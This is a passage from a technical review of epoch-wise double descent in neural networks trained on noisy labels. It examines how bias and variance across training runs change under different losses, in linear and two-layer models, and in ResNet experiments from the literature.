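| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.48 | 1.61 | 0.5 |

The central prediction for squared loss and cross-entropy is (0.5, 0.5) in both rows, so neither bias changes. Under zero-one loss the vote is tied, so whichever class is chosen, one of the two networks predicts the other. If the networks became still more confident, the squared-loss variance would approach 0.5, but the cross-entropy variance would grow without limit.

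Higher confidence can also reduce variance. If one network gives a class a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.8, multiplying their scores by ten takes both probabilities above 0.98, and the squared-loss variance drops from 0.02 to about 0.0001. Growing confidence therefore raises the average variance over a test set only if it adds more variance on images where the networks disagree about the class than it removes on images where they agree.

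Real networks become overconfident when trained on noisy labels. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet18 networks for 100 epochs on the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10. They measured overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out images. A temperature above one makes the predictions less confident. On the noisiest labels, about 40 per cent of which were wrong, the best temperature rose during training. The held-out labels were equally noisy, which by itself would raise the best temperature, but that noise was the same at every epoch, so it cannot explain the rise.

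Cross-entropy also got worse much more sharply than test error in these experiments, and the two could reach their minimum at different epochs. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains such mismatches by splitting the loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that the best possible adjustment of the output probabilities would remove, and refinement error is the rest. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total loss minimized neither.

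The choice of loss also affects how bias and variance relate in a fully trained network. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, compared the two on individual test images. Under squared loss, they were nearly proportional on correctly classified images. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, a straight line fitted to their logarithms explained 99.6 per cent of the variation in log variance. Under cross-entropy, bias and variance were not well aligned.

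### Can confidence reconcile the measurements?

Zhang and colleagues saw zero-one variance fall late in training, while Heckel and Yilmaz probably saw squared-loss variance keep rising. The four-stage example in the previous section showed that growing confidence can produce both results, but it can do so only within limits. Suppose there are two classes, a minority share $v$ of the networks disagrees with the vote, and every network gives its chosen class the same probability $c$. The zero-one variance is $v$, and

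$$\text{squared-loss variance}=2v(1-v)(2c-1)^2$$

The first factor in this product depends on disagreement and the last on confidence. The table shows two cases in which disagreement falls from 0.25 to 0.20 while confidence grows, one starting from moderate confidence and the other from very high confidence.

| Confidence | Zero-one variance | Squared-loss variance | Cross-entropy variance |
|---|---|---|---|
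| 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.16 → 0.48 |
| 0.99 → 0.996 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.36 → 0.31 | 1.06 → 1.07 |

In the first row, growing confidence easily outweighs the fall in disagreement. In the second row, squared-loss variance falls because the networks have almost no room to become more confident. If confidence is already above about 0.96 when disagreement starts to fall from 0.25 to 0.20, squared-loss variance must fall, however much more confident the networks become. With cross-entropy, a large enough increase in confidence can still keep variance from falling.

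With more than two classes, squared-loss variance can also rise without any change in confidence, when the dissenting votes spread over more classes. If all networks are fully confident, squared-loss variance equals one minus the sum of the squared vote shares. Suppose the votes first split 55 to 45 between two classes, and later the winner has 60 per cent and four other classes have 10 per cent each. Zero-one variance falls from 0.45 to 0.40, while squared-loss variance rises from 0.495 to 0.60.

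The loss alone could therefore explain the conflict between the two groups if Heckel and Yilmaz's networks were still gaining confidence during the second descent or if their wrong answers were becoming more scattered. Their appendix reports neither quantity.

Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. They split all three losses into bias and variance, but attribute only the high initial variance to the choice of loss, not the late fall. If squared-loss variance had clearly kept rising in their networks, they would probably have mentioned it.

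The choice of loss also cannot explain why the networks come to disagree less. Rescaling the scores never changes the top class, so a fall in zero-one variance means that some networks have changed their predictions. The experiments of Ranjan and colleagues suggest that this fall also occurs outside Zhang and colleagues' set-up. On the noisiest human labels, the test error of single networks went through double descent, but that of an ensemble of eight did not, even though the eight networks were trained on the same images and wrong labels and differed only through randomness in training.

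### Training loss and evaluation loss

Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on cross-entropy but mainly decomposed zero-one loss into bias and variance. Neal and colleagues decomposed squared loss but plotted zero-one test error beside it, reasoning that bias and variance should still be useful indicators of performance under other losses. That expectation is reasonable for many comparisons but unreliable late in training on noisy labels, when squared loss and test error can move in opposite directions.

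Changing the evaluation loss leaves the networks as they are and changes only the measurement. Changing the training loss produces different networks. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the labelled class. The slopes of the two losses with respect to the difference between the scores have sizes

$$\text{cross-entropy: }1-p,\qquad \text{squared loss: }4p(1-p)^2$$

For two classes, the slopes of squared loss and cross-entropy with respect to the logit are equal when the network gives the training label a probability of $p=0.5$. At both $p=0.99$ and $p=0.01$, the slope of squared loss is about 25 times smaller than that of cross-entropy. At $p=0.99$, squared loss therefore does much less to increase confidence in a label that the network already fits. Mislabelled training images are often near $p=0.01$, because a network that has learned the real pattern gives the wrong label a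 very low probability. Training on squared loss may therefore delay both memorisation and the growth of confidence, which could change the shape of the variance curve under every evaluation loss. A different learning rate could offset some of the delay, but it would not restore the relative influence of easy and hard images.

In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained and evaluated networks with squared loss on the softmax probabilities. In another experiment, they used cross-entropy for both. Variance rose and then fell as networks got wider in each case. Under squared loss, however, variance was small compared with the bias, and the total loss fell steadily with width, while under cross-entropy the total loss rose and then fell. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training loss or the evaluation loss, because both changed together and the training sets also shrank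 from 25,000 images to 10,000.

Heckel and Yilmaz followed Yang and colleagues' method for computing bias and variance, but we can't infer from this which loss they trained on. In the theoretical part of their paper, they train a two-layer network on squared loss and evaluate it with a different kind of loss, such as absolute error. If they also trained the convolutional network on squared loss, the training loss could partly explain why their variance curve differs from Zhang and colleagues'. To separate the effect of the training loss from that of the evaluation loss, one would need to train one set of networks on cross-entropy and another on squared loss, then evaluate both sets with all three evaluation losses.

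### Rescaling confidence before the split

Growing confidence causes much of this dependence on the loss function, so an obvious remedy is to apply temperature scaling to every network at every epoch before computing bias and variance. This leaves the bias and variance of the zero-one loss unchanged. Ranjan and colleagues found that temperature scaling also aligned the curves for total cross-entropy and test error.

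However, rescaling removed a double descent from the cross-entropy curve on the noisiest labels and created one in some other cases. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) describes a similar effect in a simpler classifier with one trained layer of weights. The classifier's calibration curve had a peak near the smallest size at which the model could fit its training set, and temperature scaling removed that peak.

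Even when the total loss follows the test error, its two parts need not. In the two-class example, suppose that the vote is right on every image and the same share of networks disagrees with it each time. The best temperature then makes each network's confidence equal to its accuracy:

| Disagreement | Confidence after rescaling | Squared bias | Squared-loss variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
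| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.094 | 0.375 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.205 | 0.115 | 0.320 |

The total loss falls with the test error, but the variance rises because temperature scaling lets more accurate networks be more confident. In this example, the rescaled variance keeps rising until disagreement has fallen to about 0.15. Temperature scaling would therefore preserve the conflict it was meant to remove.

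It is better to give the predictions the same confidence at every epoch. For squared loss, the simplest way is to replace each prediction with a vector that has a one for the top class and zeros elsewhere. The result is twice Kohavi and Wolpert's zero-one split, so the variance depends only on how the networks' votes fall. (Cross-entropy needs a confidence slightly below one to stay finite.)

An experimenter who has saved the probabilities can compute the squared-loss variance with both the original probabilities and the replaced ones. If the variance rises with the original probabilities but falls with the replaced ones, the networks' answers disagree less, and the rise comes from their growing confidence. If it rises with both, the networks' answers disagree more.

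## Why does variance grow in linear models, and can test loss still fall twice?

Linear regression has explicit formulas for bias and variance at every step of training. Heckel and Yilmaz use them to show that test loss can fall twice even if variance never falls. The result depends on the model learning some features faster than others.

### Gradient descent on one feature

Suppose an input has $d$ features $x_1,\dots,x_d$, and its label is the number

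$$y=\sum_i w_i x_i+z$$

where the $w_i$ are the true weights and $z$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $v$. The features are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, and the standard deviation $s_i$ of feature $i$ is its scale. The model predicts $\sum_i\theta_i x_i$. Training starts with every $\theta_i$ at zero and lowers the squared loss on $n$ examples.

At each step, gradient descent multiplies the prediction error on every training example by $x_i$, averages the results, and subtracts $h_i$ times this average from $\theta_i$. The step size $h_i$ may differ between features. If there are many more examples than features, the training average of $x_i^2$ is close to $s_i^2$, and the average of $x_ix_j$ for two different features is close to zero. The weights then stop affecting one another, and the error $e_i=\theta_i-w_i$ follows

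$$e_i(t+1)=(1-h_is_i^2)\,e_i(t)+h_ig_i$$

where $g_i$ is the training average of $x_i$ times the label noise. This is an accidental correlation, which gradient descent treats like a real one. It stays the same throughout training but differs from one training set to another, with mean zero and variance $s_i^2v/n$.

Writing $a_i$ for $1-h_is_i^2$ and starting from $e_i(0)=-w_i$, we get

$$e_i(t)=-a_i^t\,w_i+\frac{g_i}{s_i^2}\,(1-a_i^t)$$

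The first part is the same in every run, and the second averages to zero over training sets. An error of $e_i$ in a weight adds $s_i^2e_i^2$ to the squared loss on new inputs, so the expected loss, leaving out the constant noise $v$ in the test labels, is

$$\sum_i\Big[\underbrace{s_i^2w_i^2\,a_i^{2t}}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{v}{n}\,(1-a_i^t)^2}_{\text{variance}}\Big]$$

If $h_i$ is below $1/s_i^2$, then $a_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so the bias only falls and the variance only rises. With a somewhat larger step, the weight would overshoot its target and the variance would oscillate. Variance grows because all runs start with the same weights and each moves towards the weights that best fit its own noisy labels. Every feature ends up with the same variance, $v/n$, because the weight of a small-scale feature is harder to estimate but affects the prediction less.

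### Two features at different speeds

For a single feature, the sum of bias and variance is U-shaped over training. It reaches its minimum when $a_i^t=(v/n)/(s_i^2w_i^2+v/n)$, which happens sooner if $h_is_i^2$ is large. Two such curves with minima at different times can add up to a loss that falls twice.

Heckel and Yilmaz plot an example with a fast feature ($w=1.5$, $s=1$) and a slow one ($w=10$, $s=0.15$), both with a step size of 0.05. Each contributes 2.25 to the initial loss. Taking $v/n=2$ for illustration gives:

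| Step | Fast: bias | Fast: variance | Slow: bias | Slow: variance | Total variance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.250 | 0 | 2.250 | 0 | 0 | 4.500 |
| 16 | 0.436 | 0.627 | 2.170 | 0.001 | 0.628 | 3.234 |
| 76 | 0.001 | 1.920 | 1.896 | 0.013 | 1.933 | 3.830 |
| 670 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 0.498 | 0.561 | 2.561 | 3.059 |
| Limit | 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 | 4.000 | 4.000 |

Between steps 16 and 76, the model overfits the fast feature and has barely begun to learn the slow one, so the loss rises. After that, the variance from the fast feature has almost stopped growing while the bias from the slow feature is still falling, so the loss falls again. Total variance rises throughout training, so epoch-wise double descent does not require variance to fall.

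The peak in test loss does not require the model to fit its training set either. With two features and many examples, the training loss never gets near zero, so the peak cannot mark the point where the model can just fit its data, which is the explanation Nakkiran and colleagues propose for deep networks.

The loss rises again at the end, from 3.059 to 4. This final rise is unavoidable in this model because, late in training, the remaining fall in a feature's bias is proportional to $a_i^{2t}$, while the remaining rise in its variance is proportional to $a_i^t$, which is much larger. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) proves more generally that early stopping helps in linear regression for generic data and a wide variety of learning-rate schedules. The final rise can be small, though. If the slow feature has $w=90$ and $s=0.05$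 instead, the loss falls from 22.5 to 21.2, rises to 21.8, falls to 3.8 and finally rises to 4. This curve looks more like a deep network's, although the variance still rises throughout training.

Changing the step sizes removes the double descent. If the slow feature in the table had a step size of 2.22, both features would learn at the same speed, and the loss would reach a single minimum of 2.12 at about step 15. This is much lower than 3.059, although the variance would still end at 4.

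Heckel and Yilmaz tested the formula for the loss by simulating linear regression with 700 features of two different scales. The formula slightly underestimated the loss with 4,200 training examples and came closer with 7,000. Their proof requires far more examples than the simulations suggest are necessary. The required number grows with the square of the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning speeds, and it exceeds a million for the two features in the table.

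A more serious limitation is that the example needs a lot of noise. The final variance is $dv/n$, so when there are many examples per feature, it can be comparable to the signal only if the noise is far stronger than the signal. With 100 examples, $v/n=2$ means a noise variance of 200, while the true pattern has a variance of 4.5. Deep networks can show double descent with a few per cent of wrong labels. The example proves that the loss can fall twice while variance rises, but it is a poor guide to how much noise this takes in a deep network.

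### Variance from labels in other linear models

Variance from labels rises even if the features are correlated or outnumber the examples. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) analyses gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a fixed set of inputs. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training inputs along their $j$th principal direction, the variance of the learned weights after time $t$ is

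$$\frac{v}{n}\sum_j\frac{(1-e^{-\lambda_jt})^2}{\lambda_j}$$

summed over the directions in which the inputs vary. Every term rises with time. To get the variance of the prediction for a new input, we multiply each term by the square of that input's component along direction $j$. A square is never negative, so this variance rises too, whatever the input.

The argument also works for symmetric label noise if a linear model learns the one-hot labels under squared loss. In that case, $v$ is the variance of a noisy label vector, which was 0.324 in the earlier ten-class example.

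However, this covers only the variance from labels, with the training inputs and initial weights held fixed. If either also changes between runs, it adds its own variance, which can fall during training.

### Networks with two trained layers

Heckel and Yilmaz extend their theory to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. If the hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability the test loss, which here lies between 0 and 1, is at most

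$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i c_i^2(1-h\lambda_i)^{2t}}+\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i c_i^2\,\frac{\big(1-(1-h\lambda_i)^t\big)^2}{\lambda_i}}$$

plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The $\lambda_i$ are now the eigenvalues of a matrix that compares every pair of training inputs, using the two layers at initialisation. A large eigenvalue belongs to a pattern of labels that the network fits quickly, and $c_i$ is the amount of that pattern in the actual labels.

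The first term falls during training and the second rises, so Heckel and Yilmaz call them "bias" and "variance". The second term comes from the distance the weights have moved from their starting point, which limits how well the network could have fitted random labels. It does not measure the spread between runs, because weights can move a long way and still produce the same predictions in every run.

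An upper bound also cannot establish the shape of the curve below it. The bound could fall twice while the test loss falls only once, or the other way round. Since the loss never exceeds 1, a bound above 1 gives no information about it. The theorem also requires the number of hidden units to grow at least as fast as $n^{10}$, which for 50,000 images is about $10^{47}$.

Their experiment with such a network is better evidence. They generated data from a linear model with features of many different scales and trained both layers with the same step size. The test loss fell, rose and fell again, and making the second layer's step size 80 times smaller removed the double descent. (They later tried the same remedy on convolutional networks.) The labels contained no noise, so variance from labels was zero throughout and something else must have caused the rise.

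For a simpler network, an exact analysis is possible. Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, study two layers without ReLU or any other nonlinearity. They choose initial weights that let each direction in the data evolve separately. The test loss is then approximately a sum of separate curves, as in linear regression, but the speed of learning depends on more than the scale of the inputs. If the two layers start in balance, the product $z$ of their weights along one direction follows

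$$\frac{dz}{dt}=2\eta z\,(q-\lambda z)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the variance of the inputs along that direction, and $q$ is the strength of their covariance with the labels. In ordinary linear regression, $q$ affects only the final weight, $q/\lambda$. Here it also sets the speed.

Olmin and Lindsten use this to find conditions under which double descent can occur. It has a further consequence for variance, because label noise changes $q$. Suppose that $\lambda=1$, $2\eta=1$ and $z$ starts at 0.001, and that label noise makes $q$ equal to 1.1 in one run and 0.9 in another:

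| Time | $z$ in run 1 | $z$ in run 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 0.855 | 0.438 | 0.043 |
| Limit | 1.100 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

The run with the larger $q$ learns the direction earlier, so the two runs differ most while it is ahead. Variance from labels then falls by three quarters as the slower run catches up. If only one layer learned, the difference between the runs would grow steadily to 0.2. The rule that variance from labels only rises therefore fails once a second layer also learns, even though the network's output is still a linear function of its input.

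### Slow features without noise

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee propose that double descent occurs because some features are informative but slow to learn, and label noise hardly affects them. They build this assumption into a linear model. All its features have the same scale, but in a finite training set some directions vary more than others by chance. Noise affects only the directions with a variance $x$ of at least 1, which are the ones the model learns quickly. With noise strength $v$, the contribution of one such direction to the expected test loss can be written as

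$$(1-hx)^{2t}+\frac{v}{x}\big(1-(1-hx)^t\big)^2$$

and a slower direction contributes only the first term. The noise term rises early and then levels off. The second descent comes entirely from the falling first term of the slow directions, so here too the test loss falls twice without any fall in the noise term.

The model has two critical noise levels. Below the lower one, the loss has no second descent. Between the two, it falls twice and is lowest at the end of training. Above the higher one, it also falls twice, but the first minimum is lower, so early stopping gives the lowest loss. Double descent occurs only when the numbers of features and examples are similar. Unlike the model of Heckel and Yilmaz, this one can reach its lowest loss at the end of training, because its slow directions contain no noise to overfit.

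Stephenson and Lee looked for the same pattern in ResNet18, where the lower critical noise level was about 2.5 per cent. Test error was lowest at the end of training for noise levels up to 5 per cent at the standard width of 64 filters, and up to 7.5 per cent at a width of 92. At 10 per cent, the first minimum was lower than the error at the end of training. This was not true of some of Nakkiran and colleagues' networks at that noise level, so the higher critical level evidently depends on the training set-up.

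To test the role of slow features more directly, Stephenson and Lee removed the smaller principal components, which mostly contain fine detail, from the training images but not from the test images. When they kept only the 100 largest components, which account for 90 per cent of the variation in the images, the network could still fit the training labels, but double descent disappeared and the test error got worse. This supports the idea that the second descent depends on information in the smaller components, though removing them also made the training images look different from the test images.

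The weak point is Stephenson and Lee's assumption that label noise adds no variance to the slow features. In ordinary linear regression, random label noise adds the same variance, $v/n$, to every feature, fast or slow. Stephenson and Lee leave open which kind of noise best represents wrong labels in a deep network. They also did not measure variance in their ResNets, so their experiments are consistent with rising variance but do not rule out falling variance.

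### Unlearned features as a source of noise

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reach a similar explanation by a different route. A linear "teacher" generates the labels, and a linear "student" learns from inputs in which one group of features has a larger scale than the other. The test loss depends on two numbers:

$$\text{loss}=\tfrac12(1+Q-2R)$$

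$R$ measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's, and $Q$ measures their size. Pezeshki and colleagues derive both as functions of training time. At first $R$ rises quickly as the student learns the fast features. Then $Q$ grows without enough improvement in $R$, and the loss rises. Once the student learns the slow features, $R$ increases again and the loss falls. If the slow features take so long that the student practically never learns them, only the classical U-shaped curve remains.

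The student overfits even though the main formulas assume no label noise, because the labels also depend on the slow features. Until the student learns these features, their contribution to the labels acts like noise, which the student fits with the fast features through accidental correlations in the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues call this "implicit variable noise", and it shrinks as the student learns the slow features.

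Variance can therefore fall. Suppose there is no label noise and there are at least as many examples as features. Every run starts with zero weights and eventually recovers the teacher's weights exactly, so variance is zero at both ends of training. In between, different training sets lead to different weights, so the variance due to the inputs must rise and then fall. Heckel and Yilmaz's formula omits this variance because it assumes that different features are uncorrelated in the training set, which is nearly true only when there are very many examples.

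Label noise adds a term to the loss that only grows with time. Total variance then combines this term with a part that rises and falls, so its shape depends on their relative sizes. Pezeshki and colleagues do not calculate this split.

They compare their model with a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent label noise, averaging over 50 seeds. In both, a strong penalty on large weights prevented overfitting, a moderate one gave a U-shaped curve, and a weak one allowed double descent. They explain this by showing theoretically that a penalty acts like early stopping, so a moderate penalty in effect ends training before the slow features matter. However, the match is only qualitative, and it is in the network's total error, from which we cannot tell whether its variance fell.

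### Exact curves for random features

The random-feature model is closer to a neural network because its first layer is nonlinear, but that layer keeps its random initial weights and only the second layer learns. In *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, Bodin and Macris (2021) derive the model's test loss at all training times, in the limit where the numbers of input dimensions, random features and examples grow in fixed proportion. They assume that certain random quantities converge to their averages in this limit, and simulations agree closely with the results. Unlike Heckel and Yilmaz's formula, their formula does not require many more examples than features.

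When the numbers of random features and examples are about equal, the test loss dips early and then climbs to a high peak, so early stopping helps. With many more features than examples, the test loss can fall in two steps without rising in between, the second long after the training loss has settled. Bodin and Macris also find epoch-wise double descent in some settings, where the test loss does rise between the two falls. One of these settings has twice as many features as examples, label noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and initial second-layer weights with a standard deviation of 2. Its test loss has a long bump, and the second descent takes so long that they plot time on a logarithmic scale. The noise variance is a quarter of the signal variance, far less than the two-feature example needed.

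In their equations, variance from initialisation can fall during training while variance from label noise rises. The factors that multiply the label noise grow with time, as they must in a model with one trained layer, but the factors that multiply the variance of the initial weights shrink because training gradually replaces the random starting values.

Some of the initial randomness can last a very long time. With twice as many random features as examples, the training data have no effect on the weights in half of the directions. Only a penalty on large weights can remove the random starting values there, and the time this takes is inversely proportional to the penalty. The late descent that Bodin and Macris found with weak penalties may therefore partly be a fall in variance from initialisation, but their main text does not check this by splitting the loss into bias and variance. This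 process cannot explain the second descent in the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, because they trained their networks without such a penalty.

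## What could make variance rise and then fall in a deep network?

In a linear model with one trained layer, variance from labels can only grow during training, because the model fits more of the wrong labels while the features that determine how those labels affect predictions on new inputs stay fixed. A deep network's features change as it trains, so a memorised label may affect many test images at one epoch and few at a later one. Theory explains the rise in variance fairly well, but explanations for the late fall are much more tentative because they rest on test loss and signals inside the network rather than measurements of variance across runs.

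### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones. Arpit and colleagues reported this in 2017 and Liu and colleagues in 2020, and *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves it for a simplified two-class task. Each input has two patches. The first contains the signal, a fixed vector $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. The second contains a random background unrelated to the class. Before training, each label flips with a fixed probability below one half.

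The network has one trained layer of ReLU filters and learns by gradient descent on logistic loss. Let $\gamma$ be the amount of signal it has learned, and $\rho_i$ the amount of example $i$'s background it has memorised. Its score in favour of the label it was given is then roughly

$$\text{correctly labelled: }\rho_i+\gamma,\qquad \text{mislabelled: }\rho_i-\gamma$$

so it fits a wrong label only when $\rho_i$ exceeds $\gamma$.

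All the examples share the signal, so their gradients along it add up, and the correctly labelled majority outweighs the rest. Only one example contributes to the gradient along each background. $\gamma$ therefore grows faster in the first stage of training. By the end of this stage, the network assigns every training example, including the mislabelled ones, to its true class.

This does not last. Suppose 20 per cent of the labels are flipped. Each example pushes on the weights with strength $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the score in favour of its given label. At the start all scores are near zero and every example pushes with strength 0.5, so the net push along the signal is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Suppose $\gamma$ later reaches 2.5 and every $\rho_i$ is 0.5. Correctly labelled examples then have a score of 3 and push with strength 0.05, while mislabelled ones have a score of −2 and push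 with strength 0.88. The net push along the signal is now about −0.14, so $\gamma$ shrinks for a while, and the background term $\rho_i$ grows almost 19 times as fast for mislabelled examples as for the others. Eventually $\rho_i$ exceeds $\gamma$ for many of the mislabelled examples, and the network fits their wrong labels.

The most important of the proof's many conditions is that the number of examples, multiplied by the squared ratio of signal size to background size, stays roughly constant as the data set grows. The background must also have more dimensions than the square of the number of examples. The accompanying synthetic experiment breaks this second condition, with 100 examples and 2,000 dimensions, but still shows both stages. In a more realistic check, a VGG network learned to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the wrong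 labels first dropped and then climbed to 100 per cent. A method that marks the pixels behind each prediction highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, but scattered background details at epochs 81 and 121.

### How memorised labels make runs disagree

The theorems describe a single run, but they also imply that variance across runs is close to zero at the end of the first stage, because nearly every run classifies nearly every test image correctly at that point. The runs here use the same training images, with a new set of labels flipped for each run.

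The next stage depends on the test images. In the theorem, each test image reuses the background of a randomly chosen training image, with some fresh randomness added. If the two images belong to the same class, the runs in which the training image's label was flipped and memorised misclassify the test image, and the other runs classify it correctly. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the zero-one variance on such an image is 0.20 and the bias is zero, because the majority vote across runs is still right. These images make up half of the test set, so they contribute 0.10 to the average variance. The theorem's lower bound on the late test error is also 0.10, half of the flip probability, and all of it is variance.

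If every test image had an entirely new background, memorisation would do almost no harm. Two random backgrounds in $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$ of their squared length. The overlaps with $n$ memorised backgrounds have random signs, so they add up to about $\sqrt{n/d}$, or 0.1 for 100 examples and 10,000 dimensions. The network could fit every wrong label and still make nearly the same test predictions in every run. Real photographs lie between these cases, since a new picture of a frog shares some incidental details with some training pictures.

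Runs can disagree even when they have the same wrong labels. The five networks of Zhang and colleagues shared many wrong labels, and the eight networks that Ranjan and colleagues combined shared all of them, yet voting still removed much of their error. In the simplified network, the filters sure to memorise a background are those whose initial weights already respond to it. Two runs with the same wrong label but different initial weights may therefore store the label in different filters and apply it to different test images. This would be an interaction between the labels and the initialisation, which counts as part of the variance from labels but remains when every run has the same labels.

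*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* explains only the rise in variance. The second stage of training it describes ends with low training loss and test error that stays high, and its experiments do not compare predictions across runs. Training the same VGG network ten times, with newly flipped labels each time, would show whether the runs' predictions start to differ at the epoch when the networks start to fit wrong labels.

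### What has to change for variance to fall

Variance can fall even if the network never forgets the wrong labels. Suppose that every run keeps its training error at zero and is fully confident in its predictions, and that a typical test image gets a wrong answer in 15 per cent of the runs, spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The zero-one variance is then 0.15 and the squared-loss variance is 0.275. If each memorised label later affects fewer test images, so that only 5 per cent of the answers are wrong, the variances fall to 0.05 and 0.097.

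Fitting wrong labels with little or no harm to test performance is called benign overfitting. The term describes the outcome but doesn't explain why a network would overfit harmfully at one epoch and benignly at a later one. A simpler possibility is that slow runs catch up with fast ones, which lowers variance in the two-layer linear networks of the previous section whether or not wrong labels become less influential.

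### Separate paths for mislabelled images

Kubo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations (the outputs of the units) of their three fully connected networks. For each class and layer, they averaged the activations over the correctly labelled images and separately over the mislabelled ones. They computed the cosine similarity of the two averages $a$ and $b$, $a\cdot b/(\|a\|\|b\|)$, which is 1 if the averages point in the same direction.

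The similarity began to fall when the networks started fitting the wrong labels quickly, and it fell most in the layers near the output. This makes sense, because a network that must label one frog "frog" and a similar frog "ship" has to treat them differently somewhere.

| Hidden layers | Separation begins | Degree of separation | Test loss late in training | One unit becomes very active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
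| Six | About epoch 1,000 | Strong | Falls again from about epoch 7,000 | About epoch 7,000 |
| Four | About epoch 1,000 | Strong | No rise and no second descent | Just before epoch 1,000,000 |
| Two | About epoch 30,000 | Weaker | Rises | Just before epoch 1,000,000 |

Separation alone evidently does not produce a second descent, since the network with four hidden layers separated the images about as well as the largest one. The timing also does not fit, because separation in the largest network began thousands of epochs before test loss began to fall again.

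The last column fits better. In the largest network, the activation of one unit in the second hidden layer grew to more than ten times the typical activation of the other units in that layer as the test loss began to fall. Its activation depended on what the image showed, not on the label. Kubo and colleagues suggest that this unit helps to compress the general pattern of the inputs into a small part of the network. The rest of the network could then memorise wrong labels without disturbing that pattern.

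The evidence for this idea is only a coincidence in time. The smaller networks also developed such units without a second descent, but only near the very end of training, so the descent might have come later. A stronger test would hold the unit's activation at its average value from epoch 7,000 onwards. If test loss still fell, the unit would not be the cause.

Kubo and colleagues also found that, in the two larger networks, correctly classified test images had activations like those of correctly labelled training images, and misclassified test images had activations like those of mislabelled training images. This would be expected if test errors came from memorised labels, but some of the similarity would appear whatever caused the errors. A misclassified frog and a frog labelled "ship" must both produce an output other than "frog", so their activations in the layers just before the output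 will tend to be similar.

They measured loss, accuracy and activations but not variance across runs, so the second fall in test loss could come from a fall in bias, variance or both. One could find out which by training ten copies of the largest network, each with new wrong labels. If separate paths explain the fall in variance, the runs should disagree mainly on test images that some runs process like mislabelled training images, and the number of these test images should shrink after about epoch 7,000.

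### Features and the last layer

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, divide a network into the layers before the last, which turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer, which turns those features into class scores. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with 0, 10 or 20 per cent label noise, and examined 200 saved versions of the network, most of them from early in training.

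One of their tools is a linear probe, a new last layer trained on the frozen features with a strong penalty on large weights. The probe's predictions matched the correct labels more often than the real network's did, on both training and test images. The features therefore contained information about the true classes that the network's own last layer did not use well. If the probe was trained on correct labels, some of its advantage came from those labels and not from better use of the features.

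Another tool measures how well the features group images by label. If $\phi_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$, the measure starts from

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j:\;y_i=y_j}\phi_i\cdot\phi_j$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of images with the same label. With frozen, centred features, balanced classes and squared loss, this is the speed at which the loss would begin to fall if a new last layer started training from zero. Chou and colleagues rescale it so that the overall size of the features does not matter, and call the result kernel alignment. It can be computed with either the correct labels or the given ones.

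While test accuracy was falling, probe accuracy stopped improving and kernel alignment declined. The number of dimensions needed to keep the classes separable after a random projection went up, which also indicates worse features. When test accuracy recovered, the alignment of the training features with the noisy labels overtook the alignment with the correct labels. Neither double descent nor these warning signs appeared in the control without label noise.

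Chou and colleagues conclude that the features deteriorate first and that the wrong labels then dominate the updates of the last layer. This may explain why test accuracy falls, but it makes the recovery more puzzling, because a last layer driven by wrong labels should do worse on new images. The control shows that label noise causes both the test curve and the internal changes, but not that either causes the other.

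The results of Kubo and colleagues suggest one possible explanation. As features align better with the given labels, a frog labelled "ship" gets features more like those of a ship. Once its features are far enough from those of other frogs, the last layer no longer has to bend its decision boundary around it, so new frogs near its old position are less likely to be misclassified. Mislabelled images would therefore do the most harm while their features are still close to those of their true class. Neither group tested this explanation, which requires training to move the features of mislabelled images much more than those of similar test images.

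Chou and colleagues do not report the variance across runs for this experiment, but their probe is a good way to study it. An experimenter could train ten networks with different wrong labels and, at each saved epoch, fit a probe to each network's features using a separate set of correctly labelled images. The variance of the probes' predictions would show how much the runs differ in the information their features carry. If the variance of the networks' own predictions fell late in training while the probes' variance stayed level, the last layer would be causing the fall. If both fell together, the features would have become more alike in the information they carry about the true class.

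### Noise that cannot reach a test prediction

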